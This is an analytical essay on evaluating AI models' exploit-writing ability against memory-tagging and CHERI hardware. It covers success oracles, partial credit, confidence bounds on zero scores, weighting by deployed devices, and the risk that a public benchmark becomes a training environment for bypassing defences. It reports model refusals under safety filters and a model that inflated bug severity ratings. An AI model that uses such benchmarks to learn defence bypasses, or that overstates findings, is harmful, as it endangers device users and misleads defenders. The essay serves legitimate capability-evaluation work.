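Asynchronous tagging is also hard to test in an emulator. OpenTitan, an open-source security chip project, warns that QEMU's timing is inaccurate because QEMU is designed mainly for speed. This matters because the kernel's timer had only about a 2% chance of interrupting Brand's fastest exploit. If emulation slowed the program tenfold while the timer kept to real time, the chance would rise to about 20%, and the defence would look ten times more effective than it is on real hardware.

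Emulation suits CHERI better than memory tagging because CHERI's checks don't rely on secrets that an attacker could learn through timing. An emulated CHERI system should closely match real hardware on whether a bad access faults. It would still miss attacks that use timing to read other secrets, such as passwords.

A sensible plan would be to run most attempts in emulators and repeat a sample on real devices. The sample should include failures as well as successes, because some attacks that fail in an emulator, such as timing attacks, would work on a real device. Turn limits are also fairer than time limits, because a two-hour limit would penalise any model working on a slow emulated target.

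### What models know about CHERI

A model may fail on CHERI simply because its training data contains so little about it. Linux and browser exploits have decades of public write-ups, while attacks on CHERI appear in only a few papers and blog posts. Lee and Brumley found that models in ExploitBench drew on general techniques from their training data, such as standard ways to build primitives for a given class of bug. Many of those techniques don't work on CHERI.

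The tester can check how much a model's lack of knowledge about CHERI lowers its score by running each CHERI task twice, once with no extra help and once with the CHERI programming guide and a few published security analyses, which human attackers would also read. If the score rises sharply, the low score without these documents mostly reflects missing knowledge, which the next generation of models could gain without reasoning any better. The tester should give the model similar background material for the ordinary build, or the effect of the extra help will look like a weakness of CHERI.

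Debugging tools can cause the same sort of problem. Roundofthree used a popular debugging add-on that they had adapted to Morello themselves. A model without such a tool might waste many turns trying to interpret 128-bit pointers.

### What counts as success

On a protected system, a check for hijacked control flow would miss data-only attacks, which are among those that matter most. The success oracle should therefore check what the attacker has gained:

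| Attacker's goal | Automatic check |
|---|---|
| Read another user's data | The model submits a random secret from that user's account |
| Gain privileges | An account that the model controls performs an action reserved for administrators |
| Change protected data | A protected record contains a random value that the tester chose for this run |
| Escape a compartment | The model submits a secret held by the main program |
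| Crash the server | The server stops responding, which counts separately |

The secrets should change on every run so that a model can't reuse an old one. They also have to be unreachable without breaking the relevant protection. In ExploitGym's kernel tasks, the secret is on a storage device that a process can't read even if it has administrator rights inside its own restricted environment. Wang and colleagues also removed convenience functions from V8's test program because some could have read files without an exploit.

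Lee and Brumley chose a stricter check for ExploitBench to measure how close a model gets to a real browser attack. They acknowledge that checking for a retrieved secret is better for counting the bugs that lead to some form of code execution. A paired test across platforms needs an even more general check, because the same goal may require code execution on one build and changing a single permission on another.

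A retrieved secret doesn't show which bug the model used. ExploitGym uses an AI judge to determine this, but it is simpler for a tester who planted the bugs to run the finished exploit against a build in which only the assigned bug is fixed. If the exploit still works, it doesn't depend on that bug. The tester should still report this success, under a separate heading, because a capable attacker would also switch to another bug on protected hardware.

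Benchmarks also need to report crashes separately, rather than count them as successes or ignore them. CHERI reduced the FreeBSD kernel overflow to a crash, which Davis describes as a drop in severity from critical to high. Reporting the crash separately would show both CHERI's benefit and the remaining harm.

Each logic bug needs its own oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) tested four ways of using models to find such bugs, and the simplest methods worked best. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, reports that the work found flaws in macOS, Linux's eBPF system, the Caliptra security component and the Rust compiler. A tester who plants bugs knows which rule each one breaks and can write its oracle in advance.

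### Partial credit

An all-or-nothing score would probably give many models zero on the CHERI build and say nothing about how far they got. Partial credit can show this, but the steps have to fit the platform:

| Step | Tagging | CHERI |
|---|---|---|
| Reach the bug | Run the faulty code | Run the faulty code |
| Get past the check | Make a bad access without a tag fault | Use a pointer in a way the program didn't intend, without a fault |
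| Repeat it reliably | Succeed in several runs with new tags | Succeed in several runs with new memory layouts |
| Gain a primitive | Read or write a random value elsewhere in memory | Read or write a random value through a genuine pointer |
| Reach the goal | Pass one of the checks for success | Pass one of the checks for success |

Under tagging, a lucky guess should score lower than a reliable method, so the tester should report the success rate over many runs, not just whether an exploit worked once. ExploitBench's three-round rule is a reasonable test of reliability, but it doesn't distinguish a 50% success rate from a 5% one very well.

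A model that reaches the goal should get full credit even if it skipped some steps. A data-only attack may never need a general read primitive, and a logic bug needs none of the memory steps. Whether one exploit combines the steps also matters. In ExploitBench, a model keeps each flag it has earned even if later submissions don't reproduce it. This helps show where a model gets stuck, but a model that achieves read and write primitives in separate submissions may not be able to use them together.

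The tester should publish the result for each step as well as the total. I would worry much more about a model that earned three points on the CHERI build by getting past the hardware check on a few bugs than about one that earned three points by triggering more bugs that the hardware stopped.

### Reading a score of zero

Suppose a model makes 20 independent attempts on the CHERI build and fails every time. If its true success rate is *p*, the chance of this is

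(1 − *p*)^20

The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139

So a model that succeeds about 14% of the time could still produce a score of zero without extraordinary bad luck. An attacker who could make 20 attempts with such a model would have a 95% chance of at least one success. More attempts narrow the range slowly:

| Independent attempts, all failures | 95% upper bound on the success rate |
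|---|---|
| 4 | 53% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Attempts on the same bug aren't fully independent, because if a bug is impossible to exploit, every attempt on it will fail. For example, twenty attempts might consist of five runs on each of four bugs. In the extreme case where the bug alone decides the outcome, these count as only four attempts, and the upper bound on the success rate for other bugs of the same kind rises to 53%. A tester with a fixed budget who wants to generalise should usually test more bugs before adding runs per bug.

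The calculation also holds only if the model tried. GPT-5.4 refused 36 ExploitGym tasks on safety grounds and GLM-5.1 refused 23, even though the researchers had special access with the usual filters off. OpenAI's default filters, when on, stopped GPT-5.5 before it used any tools in 88% of tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro often gave up early because they judged the bug unexploitable. On CHERI, giving up may be the right decision, so the tester should record whether the model's reason was correct.

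Some targets may be impossible for anyone to exploit. ExploitGym has no known exploit for many of its 898 tasks. All the models together solved 239 of the 898, including in longer runs, and nobody knows how many of the other 659 have a solution. Each protected build therefore needs a few bugs that a human expert has already exploited on that build. If a model fails on these as well, its score of zero reflects the model's ability and not just the defence.

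Expert opinion is a poor substitute for a working exploit when judging whether a bug can be exploited. Cheng and colleagues describe a V8 bug whose known exploits worked only some of the time. Lee, one of ExploitBench's developers, and another expert had discussed a more reliable plan but dismissed it as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out successfully. An expert who judges that a bug can't be exploited under tagging might be wrong in the same way.

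### Could the benchmark teach models to bypass defences?

The main objection to building these targets is that a good test can also be a good training environment. Lee and Brumley note that AI developers increasingly use benchmarks to supply rewards in training, and they designed ExploitBench so that the same set-up works for both testing and training. Its code and containers are public. A similar public benchmark for tagging or CHERI would give anyone with enough computing power an automatic way to reward a model for getting past the defence. It would also help fill the gap in models' knowledge of CHERI, and that gap may currently give CHERI systems a little protection.

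The usual reply is to restrict access. Wang and colleagues tested models through OpenAI's and Anthropic's programmes for approved security researchers, and Cheng and colleagues say Anthropic's programme lets the company block suspicious requests more aggressively without cutting off defenders. These programmes control who can use a model without its filters, but not who can download a benchmark, so the tester would also have to keep the planted bugs, the reference exploits and the models' transcripts private. The tester could still publish the design, the number of bugs of each kind and the results for each step.

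Secrecy would prevent outsiders from checking whether the bugs were fair or the oracles worked. A small public set of bugs that the defence always stops would let others inspect the method without rewarding any bypass. Independent reviewers could examine the private set.

The case for restricting access is strongest for tagging and MIE, which protect phones that people use now. It is weaker for CHERI because few systems use it, although a model trained today might still be around when more do. Restricted access doesn't stop an AI company from training on a test that it runs itself. An outside assessor could prevent this by keeping the targets on its own machines and giving the company only the scores. The company could still learn from the logs of its model's side of each run, unless it agreed not to keep them.

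## Weighting test results by the systems in use

Testing the same bugs on several builds gives a model several success rates, such as one for ordinary targets and another for tagged ones. Readers will often want a single number, and to produce one the tester has to decide how much each kind of target counts. The usual method is a weighted sum:

score = Σ *w*_i × *p*_i

Here *p*_i is the model's success rate on targets of type *i*, *w*_i is the weight of that type, and the weights add up to 1.

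In an invented example, model A succeeds on 60% of unprotected targets and 2% of protected ones, while model B succeeds on 40% and 10%.

| Weight of unprotected targets | Weight of protected targets | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 54.2% | 37.0% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 31.0% | 25.0% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 13.6% | 16.0% |

B scores higher than A when protected targets have a weight above about 0.71. The models are the same in every row, so a published total means little unless the tester can justify the weights.

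### How many systems have the protections

Evaluators can weight test results by the installed base, meaning the systems in use at a given time, including old ones without recent protections. Apple (2026) reported more than 2.5 billion active devices in January, but that total covers all its products, most of them older than Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE).

By a rough estimate, 15% of iPhones in use, or about 4% of all smartphones, had MIE by September 2026. The iPhone 17 models were the first with MIE, and Counterpoint Research's *iPhone 17 Series Outpaces Previous Series First Year Revenue* (2026) puts their first-year revenue at over $170 billion. At an assumed average price of about $1,000, that is around 170 million phones. According to MacRumors' *One in Four Smartphones Are Now iPhones* (2026), more than a billion iPhones are in use. The estimate leaves out the iPhone 18 Pro and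 the iPhone Duo, which came later.

Phones in use are often several years old. TelemetryDeck's *iPhone Models Market Share in 2025* (2025), based on measured app use, found that the most common iPhone at the end of September 2025 was the four-year-old iPhone 13, with a 15.8% share.

Android phones with memory tagging turned on must be very rare, because Google supports it only on recent Pixels and leaves it off unless the owner or an app developer turns it on. Counting every phone with a suitable chip would therefore give tagging too much weight. Apple's Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE) has been available on Macs only since the M5 models of October 2025.

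CHERI's weight by device count is close to zero. CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) describes adoption as mostly evaluation, prototypes and early pilots. The first chip to use CHERIoT, the embedded version of CHERI, came back from the factory in early 2026 (CHERIoT, *ICENI on a development board*, 2026). Its maker, SCI Semiconductor, had planned to scale up to mass production that year (CHERIoT, 2025). The UK government's *CHERI adoption and diffusion research* explicitly does not measure the size of the market.

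Servers, routers and industrial equipment can stay in use far longer than phones. In the first half of 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA issued a directive on network devices that their makers no longer support. These devices won't get a new allocator or a component rewritten in Rust, let alone a new processor.

Attackers also keep finding uses for old flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H 2026* (2026), from a company that tracks real attacks, covers 495 vulnerabilities for which evidence of exploitation first appeared in that half-year. The evidence came more than a year after publication for 148 of them (30%), and at least four years after for 55 (11%). These figures suggest that many victims don't have the latest defences, although an old flaw doesn't always mean an old machine, since a new server can run old software.

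### Which bugs attackers exploit

Much of this activity has little to do with browsers and kernels, the main targets of AI exploit benchmarks. Infosecurity Magazine's *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild, Research Shows* (2026) breaks down VulnCheck's 495 vulnerabilities by technology: 163 are in content management systems (the software behind many websites), 68 in network edge devices such as routers and firewalls, 44 in operating systems and 40 in server software.

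The website figure partly reflects which companies are looking for flaws. VulnCheck's *State of Exploitation 1H-2026* (Garrity, 2026) links the growth since 2024 to security companies that began assigning many more CVE numbers to flaws in WordPress plug-ins. Two of those companies, Patchstack and Wordfence, were the first to report exploitation of 90 of the 495. WordPress plug-ins are mostly PHP code, where memory corruption is rare.

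CISA's own catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities gives a better view of the types of bug. MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses* (2026) ranks the ten most important types among entries from June 2024 to June 2025. Grouping its counts gives:

| Type of bug | Count | Share of the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | 34 | 33% |
| Memory safety | 32 | 31% |
| Missing or bypassed authentication | 17 | 16% |
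| Unsafe loading of stored objects (deserialisation) | 11 | 11% |
| Access to files outside the permitted folder | 10 | 10% |

So tagging, CHERI and Rust would miss about two thirds of the bugs in this group. The group leaves out rarer types, so memory-safety bugs could make up more or less than 31% of the full set of 182 entries.

Memory bugs are still more prominent among exploited flaws than among published ones. In MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026), use after free ranks second among exploited flaws but seventh in the general list of published flaws, and heap overflow ranks ninth compared with sixteenth. Cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run a script in another user's browser, ranks first in the general list but tenth among exploited flaws. MITRE suggests that attackers may prefer bugs with a more useful result, such as running code. In Securin's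 comparison of AI-found bugs, memory corruption made up only about 10% of flaws with a public exploit, so the share depends heavily on whether one counts available exploits or observed attacks.

Codasip, which sells CHERI processor designs, has studied the same records. Shaw (2026), in *A new analysis of CVE vulnerabilites*, used a language model to assign a bug type to CVE records that lacked one. The model worked well when the descriptions were clear but occasionally made up a type, including one numbered 27001. Shaw concludes that CHERI addresses a growing threat and that its developers need to improve temporal safety. Codasip has a commercial interest in the first conclusion. The second is more credible because it concerns a weakness in CHERI and fits MITRE's list, where use after free rose from ninth place to second in a year.

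These catalogues have gaps that affect the weighting. Flashpoint's *Global Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) counts 239 exploited vulnerabilities for the first half of 2026, compared with VulnCheck's 495 and CISA's 82. MITRE warns that defenders may not notice attacks that abuse permissions, so logic bugs are probably undercounted.

Attacks on protected devices are probably undercounted too. runZero's *KEVology* explains that CISA lists a vulnerability only if it has a CVE number. This rule leaves out bypasses such as the five browser ones in the Coruna iPhone kit. An assessor who takes weights from these catalogues would therefore underweight some of the rarest and most valuable skills.

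### What the AI-found bugs add

Garrity also tracked 1,061 vulnerabilities attributed to AI-assisted discovery and found that attackers had exploited 14 of them, or 1.3%. The rate for all vulnerabilities was 1.4%, so he concludes that attackers are no more likely to exploit AI-found bugs than others.

The two rates measure slightly different things. The 1.4% is the number of vulnerabilities newly exploited in the half-year, including many old ones, divided by the number published then. This implies about 35,000 new CVEs, and attackers exploited roughly 200 of those, or 0.6%, within 31 days of publication. Many AI-found bugs were also recent, so 1.3% might be a little high for their age. But with only 14 cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between 0.7% and 2.2%, and the data don't show a difference in either direction.

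The figures may also be out of date. CyberScoop's *AI-assisted security tools are finding more bugs* (2026) reports that the main bug-hunting programmes at Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft all began in April or May, so none ran for the full half-year.

The bigger problem for weighting a test of exploit writing is that the people who found and reported these 1,061 bugs were mostly trying to get them fixed. An attacker who finds a bug with AI has good reason to keep it secret, and the count also leaves out attackers who use AI to exploit bugs that humans found. The 1.3% is therefore weak evidence about what attackers with good models will do.

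### Weights by devices, harm and attackers' choices

Weighting by device count is easy to explain, but it gives an unused old phone that still goes online the same weight as a hospital's server. It can still help estimate how many people an attack could affect. With 15% of iPhones protected, model A scores 51.3% and model B scores 35.5%.

Weighting by potential harm can reverse this order, because spyware targets, such as politicians and journalists, may be more likely to have new phones. B ranks higher if a break-in on a protected phone does, on average, more than about 14 times as much harm as one on an unprotected phone. Nobody can measure that ratio well, but stating it would at least let readers judge it.

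Companies already use weights of this kind to decide which flaws to fix first. Czarniak (2026), in *Demystifying AI Exploits*, gives a formula from Mandiant, Google's security consultancy:

risk = 0.2 × severity + 0.4 × asset + 0.4 × threat

Each part of the score runs from 0 to 100, and companies can choose their own weights. A flaw with a severity of 98 scores about 40 if it is on an unimportant internal machine and its exploit is only theoretical. A flaw with a severity of 65 scores 93 if attackers are already using it and it is on an internet-facing server with customer data. In these examples, a flaw's location and attackers' interest in it affect the score more than its technical severity does.

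Severity ratings need care if a model supplies them. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reports that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of bugs high or critical, while the software's maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same bugs.

Weighting by attackers' actual choices requires a third group of targets, for bugs that don't involve memory. MITRE's counts suggest a weight of about 0.3 for memory bugs and 0.7 for everything else. Suppose that model A succeeds on 20% of the non-memory targets and B on 35%, and that attacks using memory bugs are divided between unprotected and protected devices in the same proportion as iPhones:

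| Basis for the weights | Unprotected, memory bugs | Protected, memory bugs | Other bugs | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Device count | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0 | 51.3% | 35.5% |
| Harm, with a protected phone counting 20 times as much | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0 | 14.8% | 16.6% |
| Attackers' choices | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.7 | 29.4% | 35.2% |

In the last row, B wins even though few devices are protected, because most of the attacks don't use memory bugs. An assessor who looked only for a shift from unprotected to protected devices would miss this.

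Past attacks are the best evidence of what attackers want, but they mostly show what was worthwhile when exploits took a lot of skilled human work. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that CISA's review of 2024 and 2025 found that most compromises came from opportunistic criminals scanning for known flaws, not from sophisticated attacks. If a model made kernel exploits easy to develop, more criminals would use them. Weights based on past attacks would give the model little credit for this new ability, which is much of what an AI assessment is meant to detect.

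A weighted average also assumes that the attacker can't choose the target. An attacker who only wants to break into as many phones as possible would use model A on the unprotected ones and succeed 60% of the time, whatever the assessor's weights. An attacker after a particular person's phone faces whatever protection that phone has. The average is most useful for a group of attackers with many different targets.

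### How replacement changes the weights

The weights change as people replace their devices. If owners replace a share *r* of devices each year, and a share *q* of the new ones have the protection, the protected share after *t* years is

*s*_t = *q* − (*q* − *s*_0)(1 − *r*)^*t*

where *s*_0 is the share at the start. The result moves towards *q* and never passes it if it starts below. The table assumes that no devices have the protection at first and that all new ones do:

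| Share replaced each year | After 3 years | After 5 years | After 10 years | Years until model B overtakes A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 58% | 76% | 94% | 4.4 |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% | 11.9 |
| 5% | 14% | 23% | 40% | 24.4 |

The first row is roughly right for phones. MacDailyNews' *Nearly 1 in 4 active smartphones is an Apple iPhone* (2026) quotes Counterpoint's estimate that people now replace their phones after nearly four years, and notes that more people are using second-hand phones. A phone that is resold stays in the installed base, so the true rate is probably below 25%. The other two rows are illustrations for equipment that lasts much longer.

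Some of the iPhones Apple sells are older models without MIE. CIRP (2026), a survey of American buyers, found that iPhone 17 models made up 82% of iPhone sales in the March quarter. Starting from 15% in September 2026, the share of iPhones in use with MIE would reach half by mid-2028 if owners replaced a quarter of their phones each year and every new one had it. If they replaced 15% each year and 82% of new ones had it, this would take until spring 2031. I expect a date towards the middle of that range, since Apple stops selling its older models fairly soon.

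A forecast for Android is much less certain because it depends more on Google's decisions than on sales. If Google turned tagging on by default for the Pixels that support it, the protected share would rise without anyone buying a new phone.

For CHERI, *q* is close to zero, and the first question is when it will start to rise. *CHERI Adoption Programme* (Finney, 2026) lists a shortage of chips, including ones that can run Linux, first among the obstacles in a government-funded study. The CHERI Alliance expects early demand from embedded systems, telecoms, critical infrastructure and defence, partly because their products have long support lives, but owners also replace such products slowly. If all new industrial controllers had CHERI from 2030 and owners replaced 5% a year, 60% of those in use would still lack it in 2040.

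Rust spreads differently because it can reach existing devices through updates. A phone can also be partly protected, since Android mixes new Rust with old C and C++. Help Net Security notes that rewriting large C and C++ programs can take years and cost a lot. Users may also install updates late. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* that critical infrastructure operators are fixing exploited flaws faster than before but still miss CISA's deadlines.

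### Reporting the scores separately

A weighted total can hide a large change in results on protected targets. Suppose a new version of model A succeeds on 10% of protected targets instead of 2%, with no change on unprotected ones. With weights of 0.9 for unprotected targets and 0.1 for protected ones, its total rises only from 54.2% to 55.0%. That rise could be mistaken for noise, even though the model now succeeds five times as often on protected targets. For a maker of phones with memory tagging, this would be the most important result of the test.

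The opposite can happen when an assessor updates the weights. If protected devices went from a weight of 0.1 to 0.8, model A's score would fall from 54.2% to 13.6% with no change in the model. Someone comparing the two totals might conclude that the developer had made the model safer. The lower score would fairly estimate the risk to the new mix of devices, but it would understate the risk to a factory that still had the old ones.

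Reporting success rates separately avoids both problems and lets readers apply their own weights. A hospital with 15-year-old equipment and a newspaper that has just bought its staff new iPhones need different totals from the same test. Each can calculate its total from the separate rates, but couldn't recover the rates from a published total.

Some people reasonably prefer a single score because someone has to decide whether to release a model, and a page of percentages makes it easy to emphasise whichever looks best. An AI company could address this by setting a limit for each kind of target before the test, so that a low score on one can't make up for a high score on another. Each separate score is also based on fewer attempts than the total. Two successes in 20 attempts on protected targets give a rate of 10%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, so reports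 should give the number of bugs and attempts next to each percentage.
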